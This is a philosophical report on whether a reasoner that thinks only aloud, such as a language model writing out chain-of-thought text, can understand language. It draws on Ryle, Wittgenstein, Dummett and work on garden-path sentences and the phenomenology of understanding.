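# Can a System That Reasons Only Aloud Understand What It Is Told?

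## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether understanding language requires something to happen inside the person who understands. Some hold that understanding is an inner occurrence, which speech and action merely reveal. Others hold that it is an ability, and that a person who used words well enough in public would understand them regardless of what happened in their mind. The dispute began with people, who do much of their thinking silently, but it now also concerns large language models, computer programs that produce text and often write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. The question for both is whether a person or program that reasoned only in speech or writing could understand what it was told, and what unspoken processing would add.

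Suppose a teacher asks a pupil for 27 × 14 on three different days. On Monday the pupil works it out aloud, saying that ten twenty-sevens are 270, four twenty-sevens are 108, and together they make 378. On Tuesday she goes through the same steps silently and says only "378". On Wednesday she says "378" at once, because she has heard the question and its answer so often that she remembers the number without working it out.

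Nobody would doubt that a student who reasoned through a question aloud on Monday understood it. If she took the same steps silently on Tuesday, it is hard to see how keeping quiet could have made her understand more or less. Ryle (1949) argues in *The Concept of Mind* that calculating aloud or on paper is no less careful a piece of thinking than calculating in one's head, and that they differ only in convenience, speed and ease. But when the student works silently, her teacher can no longer see whether the steps were sound.

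Wednesday's case is harder. Ryle describes a similar one, in which one boy answers a multiplication problem correctly by rote while thinking about cricket, and another gives the same answer by thinking it through. We don't say the first boy worked out the problem, but working out a problem is different from understanding it. Most adults know 12 × 12 by heart and understand the question, while a child may understand 27 × 14 and be unable to calculate it. Rote recall therefore doesn't show whether a pupil understood, so the teacher has to ask more questions, such as how many chairs there are in 27 rows of 14, what 27 × 15 is, and whether the answer could have been 3,780. A pupil who understood will answer a fair number of these correctly, unlike one who knew only the jingle.

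Even on Monday, she said that four twenty-sevens are 108 without saying how she got from the words to the number, and she probably could not have explained it. Much of what follows depends on this unspoken step.

### Understanding, and what kind of thing it is

In this report, an input is any word, sentence, request or passage that reaches a person or a machine. To understand an input is to grasp its meaning well enough to respond on the basis of that meaning: to carry out the request or knowingly refuse it, to put the sentence in other words, to draw consequences from it, to notice when it makes no sense. This working definition leaves open what grasping a meaning consists of. It also allows for degrees of understanding. In Ryle's example, an ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's tactics. Even misunderstanding takes some competence, since only a person who knows some Russian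 can take a Russian expression in the wrong sense.

Producing correct words is different from understanding them. Ryle imagines a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), describes a person who reads a text aloud without a mistake while paying attention to something else, and who cannot say afterwards what he read. Conversely, people often understand a foreign language that they speak badly.

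Understanding might be an episode, a disposition or an ability. An episode is something that happens at a time, such as a sneeze, a twinge of pain or the saying of "108". A disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and it exists even when nothing is triggering it: a glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it. An ability resembles a disposition, but attempts to exercise it can succeed or fail. Ryle adds that the abilities that matter here are not "single-track" like brittleness, which shows itself only in shattering. Someone who knows how to multiply can calculate, estimate, catch another person's slip and see that a problem about chairs is a multiplication problem. Ryle also separates skill from habit: each performance of a habit copies the last one, while a skilled person adjusts as she goes. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent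 Performance*, read this as a difference in kind, so that no amount of drill would by itself add up to skill.

People sometimes use "understand" as if reporting an episode, as in "Now I understand!", and sometimes for something that lasts, as in "I have understood this word since yesterday". Wittgenstein notes that it would be odd to ask whether someone has understood the word continuously, though the same question makes good sense about a pain. Ryle treats the lasting use as primary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that, on his view, the statement that John knows French works like a ticket that entitles us to infer that John will understand what he reads in *Le Monde*. It does not report anything going on in John at the moment.

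### What "covert" can mean

Covert processing is whatever happens between input and output that is not public. The term covers at least three different things, and arguments about one often fail when applied to the others.

Silent speech, or inner speech, which the pupil used on Tuesday, is talking to oneself in words without making them audible or visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes it as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language and often open to introspection, and distinguishes it from muttering to oneself.

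Unspoken processing is the neural or computational activity that leads to a response, whether or not it is verbal or conscious. She had this on all three days, including the day she talked throughout.

The experience of understanding is what it is like, if it is like anything, to grasp the meaning of words when hearing or reading them. Hearing a sentence in a familiar language and then another in an unknown language gives some idea of what the term means.

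Silent speech can occur without thought since, as Ryle points out, a person can run a jingle through her head as idly as she can hum it. And a great deal of brain activity involves neither words nor experience.

Any of these could also play different roles in understanding. It might be constitutive, meaning that it is part of what understanding is, so nothing could understand without it. It might be enabling, meaning that a particular creature understands by means of it, though another creature might use other means. Or it might be evidential, meaning that it is a sign that understanding is present. Philosophers who write about silent speech divide along similar lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the views that silent speech expresses thought, that it facilitates thought, and that it sometimes is thought.

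Mental arithmetic shows how easily the roles are confused. Someone multiplying 27 by 4 in columns works out that four sevens are 28, puts down the 8 and carries the 2. The philosopher Wade Munroe, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a person doing this in her head retains the 2 by silently repeating its sound, and must interpret the sound again when she needs the number. He concludes that silent speech is essential to such reasoning, not just helpful. That may be true for someone with nothing to write on, but a pupil who writes a small 2 above the column keeps the same record on paper, and she too must read it back. The example supports an enabling role for some kind of record, but it does not show that the record has to be silent, let alone that silence is part of what understanding is.

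### How much could be missing

"Only overt reasoning" means reasoning carried out entirely in publicly observable signs, such as speech, writing or a model's output text. How strange such a reasoner would be depends on how much of ordinary mental life it lacks.

1. No silent speech. Every word the reasoner uses is audible or visible, but she still remembers, perceives and recognises things as other people do. The imaginary people who can think only aloud, whom several philosophers have discussed, belong here.
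2. No memory beyond the public record. Nothing about the progress of the task survives from one step to the next except what is on the page. General skills, such as reading and knowing one's tables, remain.
3. No inner workings at all. There are the public signs and nothing else.

Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) contains a well-known model of the second grade. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, and Turing imagined one who never does more than one step at a sitting. Before he leaves, he writes a note explaining how to continue, then forgets the work entirely. When he comes back, he reads the note, takes one step and writes the next note. The note and the symbols already on the paper completely determine how far the work has got. Near the end of 27 × 14, the sheet might read "270 + 108; units done, 8 written; add the tens next." Anyone with the same schooling could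 continue from that line. Turing wanted to replace the vague idea of a calculator's "state of mind" with something physical and definite, and he was not writing about understanding. But his example shows that a long piece of reasoning can be carried out without any private memory of its progress.

The third grade differs from the others in that it describes no working system. Without the clerk, the sheet would never change. Something has to register the marks and produce the next one, and that happens in the clerk, not on the paper. Writing out rules for recognising a 7 or adding two digits would not make this step public as well, because the rules are only more marks, and something must apply them. Ryle likewise argues that knowing how to apply maxims cannot come down to accepting further maxims. A printed table of every product has the same problem, since someone must find the right row.

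Anything that turns questions into answers has workings of some kind. A mechanical calculator in a glass case has inner workings even though they are all in plain view. They are wheels, not signs, and nobody would call their turning reasoning aloud. This suggests that workings need not be hidden to count as inner. The question is therefore what kind of workings understanding requires, and whether they must include silent speech or a private memory. Whether they must include experience is a further question. The three grades do not settle it, because one could imagine a system of the first or second grade with or without experience.

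### The views at stake

On the oldest view, understanding is an inner event. Something happens in the pupil when she hears the question, and it causes her answers, which are our evidence that it happened. Ryle opposed this view and traced it chiefly to Descartes. He described it as treating mental verbs as reports of episodes in a private stream of consciousness. If the view is right, a system could reason fluently aloud and understand nothing, because the inner event might be missing.

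Ryle and Wittgenstein, in different ways, treat understanding as an ability rather than an event. Ryle calls it "a part of knowing how", and Wittgenstein places the word close to "can" and to the mastery of a technique. On this view, the pupil who calculates aloud lacks nothing that understanding requires. Her understanding is her ability to cope with things like the rows of chairs, not something separate that her coping is evidence for.

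A third group agrees that silence is unimportant but holds that understanding requires the right kind of inner organisation, and that no number of good answers is enough without it. In the standard example, from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge store of possible exchanges. Similarly, one device might multiply 27 by 14 while another looks up 378 in a list, and nobody could tell them apart from outside by asking about products on the list. On this view, the difference in how a system produces its answers can determine whether it understands anything.

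### What a language model is

The third view has been hard to apply to people because nobody could look inside them and see how they reached an answer, but we can at least look inside a language model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how these models work, and the reader needs only a few parts of that explanation.

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units that engineers tune on examples instead of programming rule by rule. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about "class" to the numbers for "it".

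A network's weights and activations are easy to confuse. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, so they differ from one text to another. Very roughly, the weights correspond to the pupil's schooling and the activations to what goes on in her while she works.

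What comes out at the end is a probability for every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time. Engineers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

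We cannot tell from a network's training goal what procedures it learned to meet that goal. A network that reliably continues "27 × 14 =" with "378" might have stored that product or might calculate it, which is the same problem the teacher had on Wednesday. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that such a system cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens.

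Many recent models have had extra training in writing out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The technical literature calls this text chain of thought. A model may write "27 × 10 = 270", and those tokens become part of the input for everything after them. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve problems whose steps must be done in order and that cannot be solved in a single pass through the layers. Latent reasoning, by contrast, is multi-step computation in the activations that the model does not convert into words between steps.

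In the terms set out above, written reasoning is overt and activations are unspoken processing. Because the growing text goes back into the network at each step, a model looks a good deal like Turing's forgetful clerk, though how exact the likeness is depends on a formal account of the model's state. The distinction between private computation and private information matters for that account. Private computation is hidden processing that anyone with the text and the weights could repeat, while private information would be facts about the system that the text and its fixed workings do not determine. Either way, the model is not a case of the third grade, because between "27 × 14 =" and the next token the numbers pass through every layer, and none of that work appears in the text.

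## Whether understanding is an experience, an event or an ability

### Wittgenstein's search for the inner event

An English speaker who hears the word "cube" understands it at once, although her use of the word stretches over years. She applies it to dice and sugar lumps, withholds it from bricks, and corrects a child who calls a ball a cube. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks how something that she grasps in an instant could fit a use that takes so long. It is tempting to answer that something comes before her mind when she hears the word, perhaps a picture of a cube, and that her understanding consists in having it. Wittgenstein tries out pictures, formulas and feelings in this role and finds that none of them will do. He never sets the argument out in order, but it has four premises:

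1. If understanding were something that happens in a person's mind, it would be there whenever she understood and missing whenever she did not.
2. Pictures, formulas and feelings all sometimes occur in people who do not understand.
3. Each of them is sometimes missing in people who do.
4. Adding another item, such as instructions for using the picture, does not help, because people can apply the instructions in different ways too.

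Wittgenstein concludes that someone who says "He understands" is not describing an event in the other person's mind. The other person's circumstances, such as his training, and what he goes on to do justify the remark.

Suppose a man hears the word "cube", a drawing of a cube comes to his mind, and he then points to a triangular prism and says "cube". Whether the drawing fits the prism depends on a method of projection, a rule for getting from lines on a flat surface to a thing in space. Wittgenstein says it is easy to imagine a method on which it does fit, though we are inclined to say it doesn't. If the man also pictures the method, say as two cubes joined by lines, he could apply that picture in an unusual way too. Wittgenstein adds that it doesn't matter whether the drawing is in the man's imagination or on the table in front of him. Nobody would think that a man understood "cube" just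 because a drawing of one lay on his table, and it is hard to see why having the drawing in his head instead should change this.

Wittgenstein's main example is a series of numbers. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches and tries to find the rule. Suddenly B says "Now I can go on!" The rule is

aₙ = n² + n − 1

so the fifth number is 25 + 5 − 1 = 29 and the sixth is 36 + 6 − 1 = 41. B may have been trying out formulas, thought of this one when A reached 19, and seen 29 confirm it. He may have noticed instead that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have recognised the series as most people would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, or just carried on writing, perhaps with a slight intake of breath and a sense that it was easy. Each of these can come apart from understanding, and it is not difficult to think of cases.

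| What happens in B | How he could have it and not understand | How he could understand without it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula occurs to him | He remembers it from a book but does not know what n stands for | He adds 12 to 29, then 14 to 41 |
| He notices the differences | He sees 4, 6, 8, 10 and adds 10 again | He works from the formula |
| He feels that it is easy | He confidently writes 39 | He continues correctly and feels nothing in particular |

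Wittgenstein also imagines a man who always seems to have just understood and keeps exclaiming "Now I have it!", but can never go on. In another case, only the words "Now I know how to go on" occur to B, and he then continues the series correctly without the formula. Wittgenstein thinks that, in the right circumstances, we would say B did know how to go on.

Wittgenstein gives two answers to the suggestion that the real understanding is a further process hidden behind all of these. First, if we found something that happened in every case, we would still need a reason to call it the understanding. Second, B said "Now I understand" because he understood, which is puzzling if the understanding was hidden from him. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a process in B's brain might make him say that he understands without his observing it, much as low blood sugar can make a person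 say that she is hungry without her observing her blood sugar.

Correct performance cannot simply take the place of the inner event, because there is only ever a finite amount of it. The formula

aₙ = n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

also gives 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, but its sixth number is 161. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and has passed every test up to 1000. Asked to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he has gone on in the same way.

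A natural objection in the *Investigations* is that understanding can't be the writing of this or that many numbers, and must be a state from which the correct numbers flow. *Wittgenstein and Dialogue* (Heal, 1995) shows that this view belongs to an imagined objector, whom Wittgenstein addresses as "you", though readers could easily take it for his own. Wittgenstein replies that the objector is thinking of the state as something like a formula, and people can apply a formula in more than one way.

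Wittgenstein suggests that when B says "Now I can go on", his words are more like a signal than a description, and that we judge whether he gave it correctly by what he does next. If B then gets stuck, we might say that he was wrong, or that he could have gone on when he spoke but now cannot. The second would be right if someone had interrupted him, but not if he had simply not known how to continue.

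Wittgenstein says similar things about reading aloud. A pupil who is learning to read gets a few words right by accident, and after a while his teacher says "Now he can read!" The question of which word he really read first need not have an answer. Experience does not settle whether someone is reading, either. If a drug gave a fluent reader the sensation of reciting by heart while he read a text he had never seen, he would still be reading. Wittgenstein contrasts the pupil with a machine that turns marks into sounds, as a player piano does. We could say that the machine began to read when someone connected certain wires. But he thinks our notion of a person's reading does not depend on any mechanism.

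The argument is strong against the view that understanding is silent speech or an experience, because B can say the formula to himself, or feel the click, and understand nothing. It is much less decisive about unspoken processing. Teachers do not examine brains before they say that a pupil understands, but people also recognised gold long before anyone knew what made it gold. A defender of Wittgenstein can answer that if we found the supposed mechanism in someone who could not continue any series, we would not say that he understood. That is probably true, and it suggests that understanding requires performance. It does not follow that performance is enough when the mechanism is missing.

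*The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, a more recent paper defending the ability view, contrasts understanding with a dog's aggression, a passing state that shows in bared teeth. A person who explains what a word means gives "constitutive evidence" that she understands it, rather than showing a symptom of something else, as the dog does.

### Following another person's words and deeds

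B had to work out a rule, but most of what people understand is what others say and do. In Ryle's example, two spectators at a chess match see the same moves, but only the one who knows the game can tell a clever move from a stupid one. The inner-event theorist says that this spectator infers what is going on in the player's mind, as someone who sees a railway signal move infers that a signalman has pulled a lever. Ryle points out that we can visit signal boxes and find out how the levers connect with the signals. According to the theory, nobody can visit another mind, so nobody could ever have checked that a given thought goes with a given move. It would follow that no one has ever understood anything anyone else said or did, which is absurd.

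Perhaps the spectator relies on her own case, where she has noticed which thoughts go with which moves. Ryle compares her to someone who has looked inside one signal box and draws conclusions about all the others. Her inference is worse than the signal-box observer's, because people don't look and move alike as signals do.

According to Ryle, the knowledgeable spectator has some competence at chess. Performing well and following a performance are two ways of exercising the same knowledge. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch shows it by tying one. She can also show it without tying anything, by correcting a pupil, predicting the result of a slip, or working back from a bad knot to the mistake that produced it. In Ryle's phrase, "the spectator is finding what the author is inventing". The spectator need not be as good as the performer, since a fine drama critic may be a mediocre actor.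 She also need not be able to put what she knows into words. A sailor boy, for example, can see that a knot is wrong without being able to describe how to tie it.

This explains well why a listener needs to know English, not psychology, to follow an English sentence. Following the speaker can take more. Michael Dummett, a British philosopher who thought of language as a rational activity, distinguishes the meaning of a remark from its point. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, he lists questions that a listener may have to settle even when she knows what the words mean, such as whether the remark was a joke or a change of subject, and which Joan the speaker had in mind. To answer them, she has to estimate what the speaker intended and what he knew. Ryle's argument shows that she does not do this by reaching into a realm that is closed to her in principle, but it leaves open the possibility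 that her brain does something very like inference about the speaker without her noticing.

### Dummett's demand that understanding can show

If understanding is an ability, a speaker should be able to show it. Dummett made this a requirement on any account of meaning. *The Manifestation Challenge* (Shahmir and HosseinKhani, 2018) quotes him as saying that the knowledge in which a speaker's understanding consists "must be capable of being fully manifested by his linguistic practice". His reason is that people can share meanings. If part of what a speaker meant by a word could make no difference to how he used it, nobody could have taught him that part, and nobody could find out whether he had it.

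Dummett's own target was semantic realism, the view that we understand a statement by knowing what would make it true, even if nobody could ever find out whether it was. Shahmir and HosseinKhani give the example "Cyrus the Great smiled before his death", on the supposition that Cyrus died alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. If understanding this sentence were knowing what would make it true, speakers would have to be able to show that knowledge in their use of the sentence.
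2. They cannot show it, because they have no way of recognising whether the sentence is true.
3. So understanding it must be something else, such as knowing what would entitle someone to assert it.

Whether understanding is an experience, an event or an ability matters a good deal because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains, an anti-realist of Dummett's kind holds that there is no guarantee that every declarative sentence is either true or false.

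John McDowell rejects the second premise. He holds that people show they know what would make such sentences true by asserting them in appropriate circumstances, as they ordinarily do, and that it is a mistake to ask for more. Crispin Wright, who refined Dummett's argument, does ask for more. He distinguishes a core ability from neighbouring ones. For "That is salty", the core ability is to taste the thing and tell whether it is salty. The neighbouring abilities include looking for evidence, drawing conclusions and saying what else someone who believed the sentence would believe. A historian has many of these for the sentence about Cyrus. She knows what a witness could have reported, and that if Cyrus smiled then his face moved. But she has no counterpart of tasting. Shahmir and HosseinKhani side with McDowell, and it is hard to see what more the historian would need to understand so simple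 a sentence. She knows "smiled" from cases she could check, and she uses it here in the same sense.

A different worry is that use may not settle meaning at all. *Manifestation and Compositionality* questions whether one can work out a determinate meaning from the way people use a sentence, or even from their dispositions to use it correctly. The two formulas for 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 show why one might doubt this. The doubt is serious if use is only sounds and the occasions on which people make them. Heck notes in *Use and Meaning* that Dummett was often dissatisfied with the American philosopher W. V. Quine's conception of use and insisted on a place for knowledge in the philosophy of language.

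Dummett denies that understanding is purely a practical ability. Suppose a friend asks whether you understood the last remark in a radio speech, in a language you know imperfectly. You can tell her straight away. If understanding were just an ability, it should make sense to reply that you have no idea and that she would have to test you. Dummett borrows a joke from P. G. Wodehouse, in which a character who is asked whether she can speak Spanish says "I don't know: I've never tried". That answer would make sense about swimming if some people, like dogs, could swim without learning, but it never makes sense about Spanish, because someone who knows no Spanish cannot even try to speak it.

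These examples show that people can usually tell whether they understand, which Wittgenstein's account does not easily explain. But they don't show that people tell by noticing an inner event. Being able to say "I followed that" might be one more ability that comes with knowing a language, and like other abilities it can fail. Dummett himself mentions the lecture that seems clear until one tries to explain it to somebody else.

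His requirement is also milder than it first sounds, because it rules out only a part of understanding that could never affect what a speaker did. A speaker need not show what she understands on any given occasion, and the requirement does not rule out unspoken processing that produces the behaviour that shows her understanding.

### Understanding at a moment

People still often talk about understanding as if it were an event, as when we say we misunderstood at first and then saw what the speaker meant. Green (2009), in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, illustrates the difference between the ability to understand and the episode, which he calls an act of understanding. He had the ability to understand the sentence "My hovercraft is full of eels" from about the age of five, but the act came when he heard it in a British comedy as a teenager. Green remarks that such acts usually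 happen to us without our intending them, so we cannot help understanding the conversation at the next table.

The best evidence for such events comes from sentences that mislead readers, which psychologists call garden-path sentences. In the well-known example "The horse raced past the barn fell", people take "raced" as the main verb, which leaves "fell" with nothing to attach to. The correct reading is "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell", with the same construction as "The horse ridden past the barn fell". According to *Does a walk-through video help the parser down the garden-path?*, readers feel that they fully understand the sentence until they reach "fell". *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations* discusses another example, "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Readers first think that Anna is dressing the baby, which leaves "played"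 without a subject, so they have to go back and reinterpret the sentence to mean that Anna was dressing herself. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* notes that this revision affects several measures of readers' behaviour, so the evidence is not limited to their own reports.

Readers do not always revise a misreading successfully. *Good enough processing*, a review of this research, describes a study in which readers gave more wrong answers to questions about the first misreading, such as whether Anna dressed the baby. They also made more mistakes about things that neither reading of the sentence suggested. The study's author concluded that such sentences are hard in general and that the first reading need not linger. The review proposes instead that readers of complex sentences may accept several interpretations, including some that the grammar forbids. On either account, a reader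 can finish a sentence somewhere between understanding and misunderstanding it.

Something changes for a reader when she reaches "fell", but it cannot be her general ability, because her knowledge of English is the same before and after. Defenders of the ability view reply that she gains a more specific ability. Before she read the word, she would have said that the horse ran past the barn on its own. Now she can say that somebody raced it and that it fell over. Gaining an ability is an event, but the ability itself is not, just as a pond can freeze at a particular moment and stay frozen.

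This explains the wording, but an event still occurs. Between reading "fell" and being able to answer the new question, the reader's brain must have regrouped the words. This regrouping was unspoken processing, and she would not have understood without it. So some sort of processing at least enables understanding, whether or not it is also part of what understanding is.

People also often understand without responding. A passenger hears that her train will leave from platform 4, where she is already standing, and carries on reading. The ability view can explain this fairly easily, because she could have told a stranger where to go. People who cannot respond are harder for it to explain. Green says that a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot speak, can still answer questions in her own thoughts. If so, some exercises of the ability are private, although a cure or a device that detected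 her answers would make them public.

Understanding could also be an event even if Wittgenstein is right about the role of circumstances. Moving a rook is an event, and one such move may be checkmate. Whether it is depends on the position and the rules rather than on any feature of the hand movement, so many quite different movements can be checkmate. Likewise, B's thinking of the formula could be his coming to understand the series, given that he has learned algebra, while the same thought would not be coming to understand it in someone who had not. Wittgenstein overlooks this possibility when he assumes, in his first premise, that if understanding were an event, all cases of it would share some inner ingredient.

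### Knowing or perceiving what is said

Philosophers of language have often treated understanding as a kind of knowledge. In *Understanding language*, Pettit (2003) describes a standard view on which understanding an expression is having propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is so. On this view, a person understands "Hund" by knowing that it means dog.

Green accepts half of this. He thinks that we understand an expression only if we know what it means, but that we can know what it means without understanding it. Someone reliable might tell you that a sentence a mile long means that 0 is not equal to 1. You would then know what the sentence meant, but you would not understand it, because you would not see how its words combined to give it that meaning.

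Dean Pettit argues that understanding does not even require knowledge. In his example, as Green relates it, a traveller in Germany with moderately good German comes across the word "Krankenschwester" and asks an old man on a bench what it means. The man correctly answers, "It means nurse," but he is senile, knows no English and says this to every tourist. The traveller's belief is true by luck, so most philosophers would deny that he knows what the word means. Pettit concludes that he nevertheless understands it, because he can now use it correctly and interpret other people's uses of it correctly. In a more extreme case, lightning strikes an English speaker in Munich and happens to rearrange his brain so that he understands the German spoken by the crowd around him.

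Green replies that the right disposition is not enough. He imagines winning an unlabelled gadget in a raffle and deciding, on a pure guess that happens to be right, to attach it to the power meter on his bicycle. He already has the right disposition at that point, but he understands what the gadget is for only after a few rides. Green thinks the traveller likewise comes to understand "Krankenschwester" after a few conversations in which nobody looks puzzled or corrects him. The lightning victim gets this kind of confirmation almost at once, because what he takes the crowd to be saying is what people would say to someone struck by lightning.

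Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett keep the link with knowledge in a different way, because they think the traveller does know what the word means. If a room contained him, six German speakers and six people who speak only English, they would say that seven people in the room know what "Krankenschwester" means, while Green would say six.

Intuitions about the traveller differ. The gadget example does not settle the matter, because understanding what a thing is for may depend more on evidence than understanding a word does. But none of these philosophers makes the answer depend on an inner event when the traveller hears the word. They disagree about whether his ability may rest on luck, and even Green thinks a short conversation would fix this.

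A related question is how listeners know what a speaker has just said. *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension* (Pettit, 2010) contrasts two answers. On the inferential view, a listener hears an utterance and works out its content from what she knows, perhaps unconsciously, about grammar and the meanings of words. On the perceptual view, a fluent listener simply hears what the speaker says, just as she sees that there is a desk in front of her. Both sides agree that a complicated psychological process takes place, but they disagree about justification. On the inferential view, the listener's belief about what the speaker said is only as well justified as her beliefs about English. On the perceptual view, her competence in English gives her justified beliefs without needing any justification itself.

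Elizabeth Fricker defends the perceptual view by arguing that we are entitled to our belief about what a speaker said because the speaker's words seem to us to have that content. Pettit accepts that understanding speech has a perceptual character but denies that this decides the question. He relies on evidence that brain damage can impair speech comprehension in much the way it can impair face recognition. This suggests to him that a part of the listener's mind that she does not control applies the rules of her language. Since she does not do this work herself, nobody can ask her to justify it. Pettit's argument therefore relies on unspoken processing rather than on the experience of understanding.

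### What it is like to understand

It may seem obvious that understanding has an experience of its own. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines two men listening to the news in French: Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English. Both hear the same sounds, but Strawson argues that their experiences are very different because Jacques has an experience of understanding. He means that grasping what the newsreader is saying is itself part of what Jacques's experience is like, not that a picture or feeling accompanies the words.

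David Pitt reaches a similar conclusion from how people know their own thoughts. In *The Phenomenology of Cognition* (2004), he observes that a person can normally tell, without inference, that she is thinking and not, say, feeling an itch. She can also tell one thought from another and identify which thought she is having. Pitt argues that she could not do this unless every conscious thought had an experiential character specific to thought, and to that thought in particular. If he is right, taking in the sentence "The train is late" is a different experience from taking in "The train is early", and the difference is not only in how the words sound.

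Critics accept that Jack and Jacques have different experiences but explain the difference in other ways. Jesse Prinz, who holds that all experience is sensory or emotional, points to the effects of knowing French on the rest of a listener's mind. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears an unbroken stream. He may also picture the flood the newsreader is describing, feel alarmed, attend to the name of a town and silently say something to himself about it. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet distinguish between causing an experience and being part of it. Jacques's understanding may cause images, emotions and shifts of attention, and these may make up the whole difference in experience, without him feeling the understanding itself.

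Pitt's argument faces a similar difficulty. If a thought reliably causes people to believe that they are having it, they can know which thought it is without recognising it by a special feel. Pitt can say that this leaves out how directly we seem to know our thoughts, but his opponents may reply that knowledge often seems direct even when it depends on a great deal of processing, as with the desk.

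Garden-path sentences offer a better test than the broadcast because the words stay the same. When a reader rereads "The horse raced past the barn fell" and finally understands it, her experience changes. Strawson could say that she now experiences the sentence's meaning. A critic can say that she now groups the words differently in her inner voice, pictures a rider and a fall, and feels relieved. It is very hard to keep all of these constant and see whether any difference remains.

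Dummett describes a fantasy that comes close to removing the sensory side of understanding. Its speakers cannot tell the sounds of one utterance from those of another, just as we cannot make out words through a wall. When someone asks to borrow a comb, they simply find themselves aware that he has asked for it. If such people could exist, they would have the content without the words, the reverse of Jack. But Dummett finds the idea barely intelligible, so it gives Strawson little help.

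Even if Strawson is right that there is an experience of understanding, it might accompany understanding without being part of it. Green gives an example that suggests this: "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore." Most people read this as a warning to take every brain trauma seriously. But a trauma too minor to ignore would be so minor that we could not ignore it. The sentence means that no trauma is like this, so we may ignore them all. Anyone who reads it as a warning feels that they understand it when they do not.

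A follower of Pitt could answer that the reader's experience is accurate about what she took the sentence to mean. That is a fair reply, but the sentence's actual meaning depends on English, and no experience of hers could determine it. So the experience is not enough for understanding.

It is harder to say whether an experience of meaning is necessary for understanding. A driver in the middle of a conversation sees a sign that says "Keep left" and keeps left. Afterwards he may remember nothing about the sign. If he could have told his passenger at the time why he was changing lanes, it is implausible that he reacted to the sign without understanding it. He may have had a faint experience of its meaning, but the main reason to believe so seems to be the theory that understanding requires one.

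The experience probably matters most as evidence, especially to the listener. It is often how she knows that she has stopped following and should ask the speaker to repeat what he said. Someone may use "understand" to mean only conscious understanding, which makes the experience part of it by definition. Jacques's grasp of the news would then differ in kind from that of a man who followed it just as well and felt nothing, but we would still not know what Jacques could do that the other man could not.

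### A listener that only answers

A listener, human or not, might give no sign of having understood other than its answers. If someone told it "The horse raced past the barn fell", it might answer that the horse fell, that somebody had been racing it, and that nothing suggests the barn fell.

If understanding is an experience, these answers would count as evidence of it only if we had reason to think that this listener, like Jacques, answers less well without the experience. If understanding is an event, it happened after the word "fell" arrived and before the correct answers came. Some unspoken process must have grouped the words correctly, and we would want to know which such processes count as understanding.

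On the ability view, a listener that answers well is exercising understanding, provided it can do so across a wide enough range of questions. But words have uses besides answering questions. Wittgenstein imagines a builder who calls "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him one. A listener that has only ever talked cannot bring a slab and has never tied a knot. Ryle thinks that a critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew. By that standard, the listener partly understands talk of knots, as an ordinary chess player partly follows a champion. It may fully understand talk about arithmetic or grammar, where most of the skill lies in saying and writing things.

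If understanding requires knowledge, how the listener came to give its answers matters too. Pettit would say the listener understands, however it acquired its dispositions. Green would want other speakers to have had a chance to correct it, which they get whenever they talk to it.

Dummett's standard is more demanding. He imagines a Martian who does not realise that humans are rational agents, but who can use instruments and a theory to predict every move in a game of chess. The Martian could pass for a chess player by making the moves that some human player would make. Dummett denies that the Martian can play chess, or even knows what it is, because he has no idea that the players are trying to win. He cannot tell whether a move that nobody ever makes is illegal, stupid, or so brilliant that no one has thought of it. A program that has learned to predict text may look like the Martian, although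 learning to predict good answers might also have given it some grasp of what makes them good. Asking it about a move that nobody has played would be a first test. But a Martian who could also predict what a grandmaster would say about that move would give the right answer too, so his answers would not distinguish him from someone who understood the game.

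## Ryle and Wittgenstein on thinking aloud

Ryle and Wittgenstein also considered a person who does all her thinking where others can hear or see it, unlike a listener that only answers and keeps any reasoning it does hidden. Neither saw any reason she couldn't think this way, and both denied that her words would need something silent accompanying them to make sense. Their arguments are strong against the idea that real thinking is silent speech, but they give much weaker support to the claim that unspoken processing is unimportant.

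### Silence and thought

Ryle believes that philosophers mistakenly treat silence as part of what thinking is because most people do most of their thinking silently. Talking to oneself silently is a skill that children acquire late and with some effort. They can learn it only after they have learned to talk sensibly aloud and to understand other people. In his view, philosophers who wonder how our thoughts ever become public overlook the fact that we need a special skill to keep them private.

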